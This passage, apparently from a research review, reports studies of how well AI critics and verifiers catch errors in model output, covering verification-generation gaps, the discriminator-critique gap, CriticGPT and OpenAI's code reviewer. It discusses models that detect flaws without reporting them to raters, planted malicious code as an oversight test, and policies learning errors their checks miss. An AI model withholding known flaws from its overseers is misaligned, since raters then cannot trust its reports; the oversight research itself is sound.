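The relative gap is calculated for each question and then averaged. Going from 50% to 60% correct on a question gives a relative gap of 20%, as does going from 90% to 92%, because each removes a fifth of the errors. This makes the relative gap the closer equivalent of the self-critique diagonal, which also measures what happens to the remaining errors.

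The difference between the two measures is clear in the results for Qwen-2, a family of Alibaba models, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored each answer from 1 to 10 with a short justification, and only answers scoring at least 8 were kept.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap, in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
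| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

The absolute gap has no clear trend, but the relative gap rises at every step. Song and colleagues report that, with suitable verification methods, the relative gap grows steadily with pretraining compute, and they conjecture that it is linear in the logarithm of compute. If so, each tenfold increase in compute within a model family adds about the same number of percentage points to the relative gap.

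The trend is uneven across model sizes. Qwen-2 gained barely half a point between 7 and 72 billion parameters. In the older Qwen-1.5 family, the relative gap fell from 6.9% to 5.5% between the 4-billion and 7-billion models, then rose to 15.0% at 72 billion. Other verification methods were less stable, and for the smallest models, checking often did nothing or made the results worse. Even for the large models, this kind of checking left most errors in place.

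Song and colleagues also varied the verifier and the policy separately. The gap rose with the verifier's pretraining compute and fell with the policy's, as in the summarisation grid. They attribute the fall to errors that are harder to detect. But a stronger policy also has fewer errors to remove, which automatically shrinks the absolute gaps they reported here, so those gaps cannot separate the two causes.

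### Facts and puzzles

Two of their tasks show that the general idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one is a poor predictor of what a given model can do. The first was Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering its answers changed that by less than a percentage point. Lu and colleagues also found smaller gains in factual recall, where greater size gave the verifier no advantage over the policy.

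The second was Sudoku on a four-by-four grid. Checking a completed Sudoku only requires looking along the rows, columns and blocks, and on large grids solving is far harder than checking. Even so, most small models did not benefit from checking. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 2.1% of puzzles, and checking didn't help. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8%, and checking nearly tripled this to 25.8%. Song and colleagues suggest, after the fact, that most models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but few checked Sudokus.

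So a task can be easy to check in principle and still be too hard for a given model to check. The ability to check may also appear suddenly as models get larger, and extrapolating from smaller models would then miss it.

The trend may also depend on the kind of model. Song and colleagues used base models, which have had only pretraining, so that later training would not affect the comparison. When they repeated part of the work on models trained to follow instructions, the trend disappeared in two Qwen families and held in Llama-2, though with only three models. Raters nearly always review models that have had such training, so pretraining compute alone is a weak basis for predicting how well those models can criticise themselves.

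### Stronger policies and harder errors

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger grid of models with later training. Its 15 models both generated answers and verified them, on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. All were trained to follow instructions. Each verifier reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and the researchers measured separately how often it accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones.

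When the policy was stronger, verifiers did worse almost entirely because they rejected a smaller share of wrong answers. They accepted most correct answers from any policy, and slightly more from strong ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison used questions that every policy got wrong at least once, so the difference was not due to the stronger policy failing only on harder questions.

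Zhou and colleagues examined the errors to find out why. Weak policies often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes. Strong ones tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it to a wrong answer. Human raters would presumably also find the second kind of error harder to catch, although the study had no human raters.

On the other side of the race, better problem-solvers were generally better verifiers, but the benefit depended on the difficulty of the question. The researchers defined difficulty by how often the 15 models solved a question on average. They scored verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the two counts, on which guessing earns 50%:

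- **Medium questions**, solved 40–50% of the time: balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own problem-solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9.
- **Hard questions**, solved 10–30% of the time: in mathematics it levelled off at around 65% after an early rise, and in the other two subjects it stayed flat.
- **Easy questions**, solved 80–90% of the time: it rose steadily at first, then sharply among the most capable verifiers.

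The plateau on hard questions is the most worrying result for self-critique. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, but on hard questions their own solutions were frequently wrong. Of the correct answers that verifiers rejected in the hard set, 39% had been compared with one of these wrong solutions. When the policy was strong, a stronger verifier also helped little more than a weak one. In mathematics, neither GPT-4o nor Qwen2.5-7B raised the accuracy of strong policies' answers by more than about ten points.

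This is not evidence of a permanent ceiling. A question counts as hard only relative to those 15 models, which are all now well behind the frontier, and a much better solver might make fewer faulty comparisons. The study also measured verdicts, but a critique that points out a suspicious step without giving a verdict could still help a rater.

Models that reason at length before answering are more like current policies. Zhou and colleagues found that longer reasoning improved verification, but that errors by stronger policies remained harder to detect. Lu and colleagues' results on self-checking in Qwen3 and DeepSeek are consistent with this.

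*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports results more favourable to scale. It tests a method in which Qwen models keep training during use and filter out errors with their own checks. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, the method produced larger gains in the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct. At 0.6 and 1.7 billion, results improved on two mathematics sets but declined slightly on AMC, another mathematics set, and GPQA, a set of science questions. The paper attributes the pattern to larger models' better reasoning and verification. Because the method trains answering and checking together, we cannot tell from the gains which improved faster.

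### When one ability feeds the other

Training a model's critique can improve its generation, and vice versa, which complicates comparing their growth rates. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained only to check their own answers in mathematics became about as good at producing answers as models trained directly to produce them, and used much less text to do so. A developer who improves a critic may therefore also have found a way to improve the policy, whose remaining errors may then be harder to catch.

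Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models filter their own answers to GSM8K, trained the models on the remaining answers, and repeated the process. The models improved, but the gap between their ability to check answers and their ability to generate them shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. After that, the models' checks no longer separated right answers from wrong ones well enough to raise accuracy.

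The models' answers also became less varied. The models were more likely to succeed within a few attempts but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. On some questions, a model had converged on a wrong answer that its own checks accepted. Using the stronger 72-billion-parameter model as the verifier did not prevent this in the 7-billion-parameter policy, because the stronger verifier also accepted some wrong answers and training made those more common. Variety did not fall when an answer key replaced the verifier.

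When a model is trained on its own criticisms, the errors that remain are the ones it is least likely to report to a rater. Its success at criticising earlier answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will criticise the answers it gives after training.

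## Flaws a model can detect but does not explain

A critic may fail to report an error because it did not recognise it. It may also detect that an answer is bad without explaining why, which leaves the rater with nothing to check. The second failure can occur even when the critic is as capable as the model it reviews.

A critic sometimes can't explain a flaw it detects. A judgement based on an overall impression, or on many weak statistical signs, can be accurate even if nobody could explain it in a sentence. Most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance, for example, but Saunders and colleagues point out that it is hard to say why a particular photo of a cat does not show a dog. In other cases the critic could explain the flaw, but its training has not made it likely to. The critics in the 2022 experiments, for instance, learned to imitate labellers, so they were unlikely to mention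 flaws of a kind labellers rarely wrote about.

A randomly chosen answer from those experiments, about measures against the coronavirus, shows the difference between a score and a critique. The model gave the answer an 88% chance of being flawed. One of its critiques was "This is inaccurate and should be omitted", which the rater marked unhelpful. It didn't identify what was inaccurate. Another critique was that the article never described a Navy ship as moving people away from coronavirus hotspots. The rater could check that claim and accepted it.

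### Putting scores and critiques on one scale

A discriminator produces numbers and a critic produces text, so their abilities are hard to compare directly. Saunders and colleagues compared them by using each to choose between two answers, then measuring the quality of the answers chosen. This is best-of-N with N equal to 2, and it yields three quantities:

1. **G (generation).** The policy answers each question. G is the average quality of a single answer.
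2. **D (discrimination).** The policy answers each question twice. The discriminator scores both answers, and the researchers keep the one it rates less likely to be flawed. D is the average quality of the answers kept.
3. **C (critique).** The critic writes a critique of each of the two answers. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less severe critique. An invalid critique counts as the least severe of all. C is the average quality of the answers kept.

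The same network did all three jobs. The gaps are the differences between the results:

*generator-discriminator gap = D − G*

*generator-critique gap = C − G*

*discriminator-critique gap = D − C*

If D is above G, the model can tell its better answers from its worse ones. If C is above G, a rater who sees the critiques can too. A positive D − C means that a rater with only critiques to go on is worse than the model at telling good answers from bad.

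Comparing two answers to the same question avoids two problems with ordinary accuracy. A discriminator could look accurate by recognising hard questions, on which most answers are flawed, even if it couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. Larger policies also give fewer flawed answers, which would make accuracy hard to compare across model sizes.

Suppose a policy answers correctly half the time, so that G is 50%. Two independent answers are both wrong in a quarter of cases, and no method of choosing can help there, so even a perfect choice gives only 75%. Saunders and colleagues also report results as a win rate, the chance that the chosen answer beats an ordinary answer from the same policy, with a tie counting as half a win. When answers are simply right or wrong, this is:

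*win rate = (1 + accuracy of the chosen answers − G) / 2*

The perfect choice therefore has a win rate of (1 + 0.75 − 0.50) / 2, or 62.5%. Suppose D is 70% and C is 62%. The generator-discriminator gap is 20 points, the generator-critique gap is 12 and the discriminator-critique gap is 8. As win rates, D is 60% and C is 56%, so each gap is half as large.

The 8 points are easier to interpret if we look only at pairs with one right and one wrong answer. These mixed pairs make up half the total, and they are the only ones where the choice matters. A quarter of pairs contain two right answers, so they add 25 points whichever answer is chosen. To reach 70%, the discriminator must pick the right answer in 90% of mixed pairs (25 + 0.9 × 50 = 70). The critiques lead to the right answer in only 74% of them.

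The size of the gap also depends on how often the policy is right. If it were right 90% of the time, only 18% of pairs would be mixed, and the same two levels of skill would produce a gap of about 3 points instead of 8. The gap may therefore narrow as models improve because fewer pairs are mixed, even if the critic's explanations are no better.

### Results on five tasks

Saunders and colleagues measured the gaps on summarization, with people judging quality, and on four artificial tasks that a program could check.

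| Task | What a critique states | D − C |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Any flaw in the summary | Positive |
| 3-SAT: give true or false values to variables so that every clause in a formula holds | A clause that does not hold | Positive |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| RACE: answer multiple-choice questions about a text | A wrongly answered question and its right answer | Negative |
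| Putting words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two words in the wrong order | Negative, according to the appendix; the main results do not list it |

Choosing outputs with either the discriminator or the critiques worked better than choosing at random, except where a model could not do the task at all. On summarization, the advantage of both methods over random choice may have grown slightly with model size, but the gap between them stayed about the same. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, but these remained less useful than the discriminator's scores. On most of the artificial tasks, the gap may have shrunk with model size. It seemed to grow on RACE, where the critiques were already close to perfect.

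On summarization, the researchers generated eight critiques per answer and showed the rater the one that the model rated most helpful. This led to better choices than showing a single critique drawn at random, and showing all eight worked even better. Both methods still seemed to do worse than the discriminator.

Another test used pairs of human-written summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading. The largest model's discriminator picked the honest summary more often than a method based on the model's critiques, which chose the summary whose best critique the model rated less helpful. The critique method improved as the model generated more critiques, but appeared to level off below the discriminator's accuracy. The better summary was known in advance, so the result doesn't depend on raters noticing flaws. But the model's helpfulness ratings may favour petty critiques over serious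 ones, which would make the critiques look worse than they are.

### How critiques can beat the discriminator

Someone checks the critic's critiques before they count, which gives the critic an advantage in this measurement. The gap can therefore be negative, even though a critic that explains a flaw must presumably have detected it.

The critic has to criticise both answers, even if one is perfect. When the task is addition, it might claim that each of the two sums has a wrong digit, without being confident about either claim. The checker, who knows the truth, rejects the false claim and accepts the true one, which identifies the wrong sum. The discriminator doesn't get this help from the checker.

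Suppose the checker in the worked example never makes a mistake. A critic that names the real flaw in 48% of wrong answers settles 48% of mixed pairs, and a coin toss gets half of the rest right. Together these give the right choice in 74% of mixed pairs, as above, and a C of 62%. If the critic names the flaw in 90% of wrong answers, the right choice is made in 95% of mixed pairs and C is 72.5%. That is higher than the discriminator's 70%, so the gap is −2.5 points.

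Guessing works best when there are few possible critiques. With two RACE questions of four options each, the critic can propose only six corrections. A summary can be wrong in far more ways, so a guess rarely identifies a real flaw.

Writing a critique may also help the model think through the problem. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the checker was the main cause, and that the gap would be positive on these tasks if the model had to judge its own critiques, but they did not test this. They expected the effect to be small for large models on realistic tasks, because checking a critique is much easier than finding one. Any such effect is a benefit of keeping a person in the process.

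Critiques may also have an advantage when the discriminator's training labels are wrong. Suppose no human reviewer knows about a common security weakness in code. Reviewers will label code with that weakness as sound, and a discriminator trained on those labels will learn to approve it. A critic could still point out the weakness if it had learned what kinds of claims reviewers can confirm.

### Hidden knowledge, style cues or noise

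OpenAI took the positive gap on summarization to mean that models know about problems that they "can't or don't articulate", though the paper's abstract says only that they may. The gap has at least two other possible explanations, which would matter less to a rater.

A discriminator can be right for reasons unrelated to any specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise a labeller's writing style and have learned that this person's summaries tend to contain more flaws. A critic could not cite that pattern to a rater as a flaw in the summary. The gap between detecting and explaining flaws would then be real, but the critic would not be leaving out anything the rater could use.

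*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a correct verdict based on appearances. A user asked for advertisements with a limit of 100, which the human experts took to mean characters. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 both preferred the same response as the experts, but o3-mini chose it for its "Under 100 Characters" label, its emoji and its clear separation of the options. The experts rejected the other response partly because it exceeded the limit and left out the product's name, and o3 found both faults.

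Style seems a weaker explanation for the result of the test with honest and misleading summaries. In the assistance experiment, the same person wrote both summaries in each pair. If the test used pairs from that collection, recognising the writer would not help the discriminator choose between them. Deliberately misleading writing may still have telltale signs, such as vagueness.

Human error can also create a gap. In the worked example, a critic that named every flaw would reach 75% with a perfect checker. If the checker wrongly rejected a fifth of the valid critiques, C would fall to 70%, and the missing 5 points would look like knowledge the critic had failed to express. On summarization, the discriminator could also gain an advantage by learning the raters' tastes and mistakes, because it was trained on judgements from the same kind of rater who later assessed the chosen answers.

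The 3-SAT result is the best evidence that labellers' styles and errors in checking critiques do not fully explain the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them. The task involves no labellers with recognisable styles, and a program checks every critique without error, yet the models were still better at choosing between two solutions than at naming a clause that failed. A model might choose correctly by estimating from the overall pattern how likely a solution is to work, so detecting a flaw without explaining it does not mean that the model has internally identified the failing clause.

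Evidence from grammar tests also makes it plausible that models have knowledge they don't express. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared chat models' implicit knowledge of grammar with what they could express when asked. Implicit knowledge was greater in 89.3% of combinations of language and model size for the best-resourced languages, and in 66.7% for the least-resourced. However, judging grammar is simpler than explaining a flaw.

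### Leike's assessment

Leike, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, later called the gap "surprisingly small" in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He said his team had since struggled to find a clean example of the problem, either in toy tasks or in a code dataset built for the purpose. He argued that if models held back much of what they knew, this should be easier to demonstrate. He still found it worrying that the gap did not shrink with model size.

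The failed attempts are some evidence, but Leike gives no figures for them, and his own paper had found a positive gap on 3-SAT. The models were also well below human ability on most difficult work, and he accepts that favourable results with such models may not last.

In Daniel Filan's 2023 interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike described a different way to measure the gap. Someone plants a subtle flaw in a good answer. Researchers train a discriminator to tell the original from the flawed version and record its accuracy. They then ask the model to critique the flawed version and record how often the critique identifies the planted flaw. A small difference between the two rates would be reassuring if a copy of the model had planted the flaw, such as malicious code, because the critic should have the same information about the flaw as the copy and report it.

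The two scores can't be compared directly, because guessing raises the discriminator's score much more than the critic's. A discriminator that guesses between two versions is right half the time, while a critic that guesses will almost never name the planted flaw. Suppose both recognise 40% of the flaws. The discriminator guesses on the other 60% and gets half of them right, so it scores 70% and the critic scores 40%. Subtracting one score from the other would give a 30-point gap, even though both recognise the same share of flaws.

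Leike's argument that a small gap is reassuring assumes that the discriminator finds whatever the model knows. Training can adjust every part of the network at once, so he expects it to find relevant knowledge wherever that is stored. He gives a deliberately unrealistic illustration in which a single neuron signals whether code is bad. The number of examples needed to find that neuron, he says, grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so a network with a billion neurons would need about 30 examples.

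Filan objected that the training might instead produce a discriminator that detects things that only look like problems to people. Leike replied that models could plant the flaws and people could verify the stated reason why the altered version is worse, though he conceded that this is not truly ground truth. A small gap is also limited reassurance because a flaw that both the discriminator and the critic miss adds nothing to the gap, and the rater is never told about it.

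### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Few researchers have repeated the 2022 measurement. Recent work more often studies the generation-verification gap, a term that covers at least three different phenomena, according to *The Future of Facts* (2026). The later studies closest to work on the discriminator-critique gap count how often a model reaches the right verdict but gives a wrong reason. Because the model states its verdict and reason together, these studies can show a mismatch between the two, but they can't detect knowledge that influenced neither.

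The closest comes from Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*. They had eleven models judge 888 proofs in university-level mathematics, all written by models. Experts had already marked the errors in each proof and separated fatal ones from slips that were easy to repair. The researchers counted how many invalid proofs each model rejected, then how many it rejected for reasons that matched the experts'. Another model made the comparison with the experts' notes, and agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. Six of the eleven are shown here:

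| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason | Difference, in points | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 73.3% | 55.1% | 18.2 | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 14.8 | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 50.8% | 14.2 | 33.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% | 9.9 | 6.0% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 38.7% | 30.7% | 8.0 | 4.8% |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 2.9 | 3.6% |

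The difference averaged 12.3 points across all eleven models and was generally largest for those that rejected the most invalid proofs. The share of correct rejections with faulty reasons varied less, ranging from 17% to 27% for every model except Claude-Opus-4.8, which had 8%. Newer models have since replaced the strongest of those tested, but among the tested models, those that detected more invalid proofs did not clearly have a smaller share of faulty explanations.

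Much of the difference may be luck. Nearly all of GPT-5.5-xhigh's rejections of valid proofs came from excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a serious error. If it rejected proofs over trivial issues just as often among the 44.9% of invalid proofs for which it did not give the right reason to reject, it would reject about 9.5% of all invalid proofs on trivial grounds, roughly half of the 18.2 points. In those cases, it would not have detected the fatal error. A rater who checked its objection would rightly dismiss it and might then accept the proof.

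A human evaluation in *RealCritic* found a similar mismatch on reasoning problems. Critics gave the right verdict on 81.3% of solutions, but nearly a third of those verdicts came with a low-quality critique. In another 14.6% of all cases, the verdict was wrong but the critique was high-quality. A rater who discarded every critique with a wrong verdict would therefore lose some useful ones.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that choose the better of two responses and measured the share of correct choices for which the judge gave the wrong reason. On one dataset, this share was 27.4% for the small model Qwen3-4B, 10.3% for GPT-5 in chat mode and 3.4% for GPT-5 with reasoning. Stronger models generally did better, and reasoning before the verdict usually helped, although it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's share from 13.9% to 18.9%. Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest share, at 1.7%,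 but it also wrote the reference reasons for that dataset and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them, so the measure may favour judges that reason as Gemini does.

These results are more encouraging than those on proofs, but explaining a preference is easier than explaining why a proof is wrong. A judge can often justify a preference by pointing to one obvious difference between two responses, but to reject a proof for the right reason, it has to find the fatal error in a long argument without a better version to compare it with.

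Wang and colleagues had each model list a fixed number of reasons, then counted how many of the reasons written by human experts appeared in the list. Even the best models recovered only about 40%. Some of the models' other reasons may have been valid points that the experts had not listed, so this does not mean that 60% of the explanations were wrong. The measure still distinguished models with similar accuracy. Although o3-mini chose the better response about as often as o3, it recovered almost 50% fewer of the experts' reasons.

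Whether a judge's reasons are right can matter when its verdicts train a policy. Lai and colleagues trained the same policy separately with two judges of similar accuracy. One judge gave wrong reasons for 37–62% of its correct choices, depending on the dataset, and the other for 20–40%. Rewards rose in both cases, but the policy trained with the first judge got much worse on outside tests, while the other kept improving. Because the comparison covered only two judges, something other than their reasons may have caused the difference.

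Some developers now check a critic's reasons as well as its verdicts. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) added a second check so that its proof verifier would report fewer nonexistent errors. *Judging the Justification* (2026) scores reasons separately, and gave a low score to a correct verdict whose explanation endorsed the conversion error that should have decided the verdict. In *Critique-RL* (2025), a critic could detect one error after its first stage of training, but it suggested a useful correction only after the second.

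Training a model to explain flaws may also help it detect them. Kong and colleagues trained one verifier on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons, then tested both on 94 new proofs. The first rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs and the second rejected 72.1%, a difference of only a few proofs.

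## Training and extra computation as substitutes for a larger critic

When no model larger than the policy is available to review it, a developer can train a model of the same size specifically to criticise, or let a model of that size do more computation on each answer. McAleese and colleagues did both in 2024 with CriticGPT. CriticGPT started from the same pretrained checkpoint as ChatGPT, the policy whose code it reviewed, so neither had an advantage in size or pretraining. It was also trained with less computation than ChatGPT after pretraining.

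### Training a critic on planted bugs

Saunders and colleagues trained their 2022 critics to imitate people. McAleese and colleagues instead wanted to reward a critic for good critiques, so they needed raters who could tell good critiques from bad ones. This is difficult with ordinary code because raters may be unable to confirm an obscure claim or notice what a critique missed, and many answers contain no serious flaw. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert bugs into code.

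1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to introduce a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic always finds it, the contractor is supposed to plant a harder one.
3. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code. Three come from models and the fourth is the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor records whether each critique names the planted bug, misses other serious problems, invents a problem or makes a trivial complaint, and ranks the critiques overall.
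4. The researchers train the critic on these rankings with a reward model and reinforcement learning, as in ordinary RLHF.

In one example, a function was supposed to create several separate lists. A contractor changed it to return the same list several times, so editing one would change them all. Anyone who knows about this bug can easily check whether a critique mentions it. Raters agreed with each other more often when they had a description of a known bug, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

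McAleese and colleagues then added a search at the time of use. They forced the model to quote part of the code, sampled four possible comments, and kept the two that the reward model scored highest. They repeated this for four rounds, producing 28 candidate critiques. The final choice was the critique with the highest value of:

*reward score + bonus × number of passages quoted*

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, so the developer can choose how thorough the critic should be without retraining it.

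On planted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided contractors more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT prompted for a critique both caught many more of these bugs than the contractors did. The researchers thought this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and also because they sometimes didn't know a particular software library.

The researchers also trained discriminators to tell altered from unaltered code. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A discriminator's score is therefore not an upper limit on what a critic of similar size can find.

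### How training came to be worth 30 times the compute

To compare training with size, McAleese and colleagues built a family of models, the smallest with about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. At each size they measured how often the ordinary ChatGPT version and the trained critic, without search, missed a planted bug. Larger models missed fewer bugs, and trained critics missed fewer than ordinary models of the same size. The researchers extended the trend for ordinary models beyond GPT-4 and estimated that an ordinary model would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match the trained critic's miss rate.

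This kind of estimate is very sensitive to the slope of the trend. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute lowers the miss rate by *s* percentage points, and training lowers it by *d* points. The equivalent increase in compute is then:

*10<sup>d/s</sup>*

If *d* is 15 points and *s* is 10, both invented values, the result is about 32. It rises to 100 if *s* is 7.5 and falls to 10 if *s* is 15. The researchers called their extrapolation naive, and they had no model larger than GPT-4 to test it on.

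The estimate also applies only to planted bugs. Most of the critic's training data contained bugs planted the same way as those in the test, and the critic learned to leave out of its critiques many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The test may also have been unusually hard for ChatGPT, since contractors had checked many of the training bugs against ChatGPT to make sure it sometimes missed them.

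McAleese and colleagues also tested the critics on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had caught. The trained critic without search could be less thorough on these than ordinary ChatGPT, so ChatGPT would need no extra compute to match it on that measure. Part of the reason is that production ChatGPT had received far more training after pretraining. When the researchers compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount, CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs and made fewer false claims. Training on planted bugs therefore helps with natural ones, but nobody has estimated how much larger a model would have to be to get the same benefit without it.

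### Finding more bugs and inventing more

A critic's *recall* is the share of real flaws it reports, and its *precision* is the share of its reported flaws that are real. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include an invented or trivial problem. A critic can therefore raise its recall just by making more claims.

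With reinforcement learning alone, CriticGPT made fewer false claims than ChatGPT but also missed more natural bugs. The search made its critiques longer and more thorough, with four quoted passages on average at the standard setting. At most settings, CriticGPT offered a better combination of thoroughness and accuracy than ChatGPT. When the researchers gave ordinary ChatGPT the same reward model and search, its critiques improved but never became as precise as CriticGPT's, so search did not fully substitute for training.

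The researchers didn't know which setting would produce the best training data, because collecting ratings and training a new policy at each setting was too expensive. They assumed that helping raters catch more bugs would lead to a better policy, but acknowledged that this might be wrong, because a critic could also introduce consistent biases into the ratings.

### What contractors added to CriticGPT

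In the team experiment, contractors started with a review form containing CriticGPT's comments. They could keep, edit or delete these and add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but added new ones less often.

Teams of contractors and CriticGPT wrote critiques that were much more thorough than those of contractors working alone, and about as thorough as CriticGPT's. The teams' critiques contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than the contractors'. No search setting gave CriticGPT alone as good a combination of thoroughness and accuracy. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing bad comments.

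This advantage doesn't show up in raters' overall preferences. On natural bugs, raters preferred the team's critique to an unaided contractor's 60.4% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's to the contractor's 62.8% of the time. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so neither the team nor the critic alone is clearly better. A person had already caught every bug in this set, so the comparison also doesn't measure how well either would do on natural bugs that people usually miss.

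Contractors did not remove every false claim. In its announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI acknowledged that raters sometimes made mistakes after seeing problems the model had invented, and that the study covered short answers and errors that a critic could point out in one place.

### Answers that raters had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code, so they were outside CriticGPT's specialist training. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers the first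 had called flawless.

The 24% covers only answers that the critic flagged, so the fourfold difference overstates how many more flaws the process finds. Suppose the critic flagged 250 of 1,000 "flawless" answers. Contractors would downgrade 60 of them (24% of 250), the same number as if a second rater had checked all 1,000 without help. The critic would have reduced the reviewing work by three-quarters without finding more flaws. If it flagged 500 answers, contractors would downgrade 120. The researchers did not report what share of answers the critic flagged.

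Some of the downgrades may also have been wrong, because there was no independent record of the answers' real flaws and a contractor could have believed a false critique. Even so, the result suggests that a critic can help choose which answers to check again. The researchers improved the selection by starting with the answers whose critiques had the highest reward scores, which raised the chance of finding a real problem and reduced the rate of invented ones.

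### OpenAI's code reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues developed an automatic reviewer descended from CriticGPT. By December 2025, OpenAI was using it on all proposed code changes within the company. The reviewer shares an underlying model with Codex, the company's code generator, but that model is trained on reviewing as a separate task.

CriticGPT saw only a short piece of code. Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 read the whole code repository and run programs, and it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than it did without these abilities. Specialised training improved the results further. Better information and tools therefore raised both recall and precision, whereas asking a model for more comments raises recall but lowers precision.

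The developers gave up some recall for higher precision because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They do the opposite in the automatic checks used to train the code generator, where catching as many errors as possible matters more than avoiding false alarms. Those checks can also use information about the task that the reviewer doesn't have.

*OS-Themis* (2026), which is about critics that reward agents for operating computer interfaces, explains that if a critic accepts failed attempts as successes, training reinforces the failures. Wrongly rejecting some successes does less harm, as long as enough are still rewarded for the policy to learn from.

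A critic that assists raters has to limit both missed flaws, which affect the ratings used to train a policy, and false alarms, which take up the time of the person who has to read every comment. The best setting for a code reviewer may therefore be too cautious for rating.

The reviewer needed little computation to find many of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed. More computation mostly made its confidence more accurate and reduced false alarms, though the test could not measure whether it also found new bugs.

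Trębacz and colleagues also report how programmers responded to the reviewer in practice:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes written entirely by Codex's cloud version that received comments | 36% |
| Comments on those changes that led to a code edit | 46% |
| Comments on changes written by people that led to a code edit | 53% |
| Reactions to comments that were positive | Over 80% |
| Changes from outside OpenAI reviewed per day, as of October 2025 | More than 100,000 |

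The similar rates of edits for Codex and human code are some evidence that the generator has not learned to write bugs that its own reviewer ignores. But these rates only cover comments the reviewer made, so they don't count any bugs it missed in Codex's code. Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer accepted changes that later needed bug fixes, which is better evidence about missed bugs, but they give no figures.

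An edit is also an imperfect sign that a comment was right. In a talk about the system, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. Several times, she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then investigated for an hour and found it was right. A programmer with less time might have dismissed these comments. She also said that people had begun to treat the reviewer's approval as proof that code was safe.

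### Training for advice and training for verdicts

*Critique-RL* separates two parts of a critic's training, whereas OpenAI's results do not show which parts matter most. In its experiments, a policy answers a math question, a critic labels the answer right or wrong and suggests improvements, and the policy revises the answer. Both models start from the same base model, and only the critic keeps learning.

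In early experiments, rewarding the critic whenever the revised answer was correct made it too conservative. It kept the policy from changing right answers to wrong ones but did little to fix wrong answers. Another reward gave the critic 1 point when a wrong answer became right, 0.2 when a right answer stayed right, and nothing when the revised answer was wrong. This made the critic too aggressive. It led the policy to fix more wrong answers but also to abandon right ones, as one would expect when a correction earns five times as much as leaving a right answer alone.

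None of the rewards based on the revised answer taught the critic to recognise both right and wrong answers well. As it got better at recognising one, it got worse at recognising the other. *Critique-RL* therefore trains the critic in two stages. The first rewards only correct verdicts. The second rewards correct revised answers, keeps a smaller reward for correct verdicts, and penalises the critic for moving too far from what it learned in the first stage.

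The results below are for a policy and critic with 7 billion parameters each, tested on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. CTRL and Retroformer are earlier methods that reward the critic based only on the revised answer.

| Critic's training | Correct final answers | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 45.7% | – |
| Imitation of example critiques | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Retroformer | 52.3% | 68.0% |
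| CTRL | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| *Critique-RL*, both stages | 58.4% | 85.2% |

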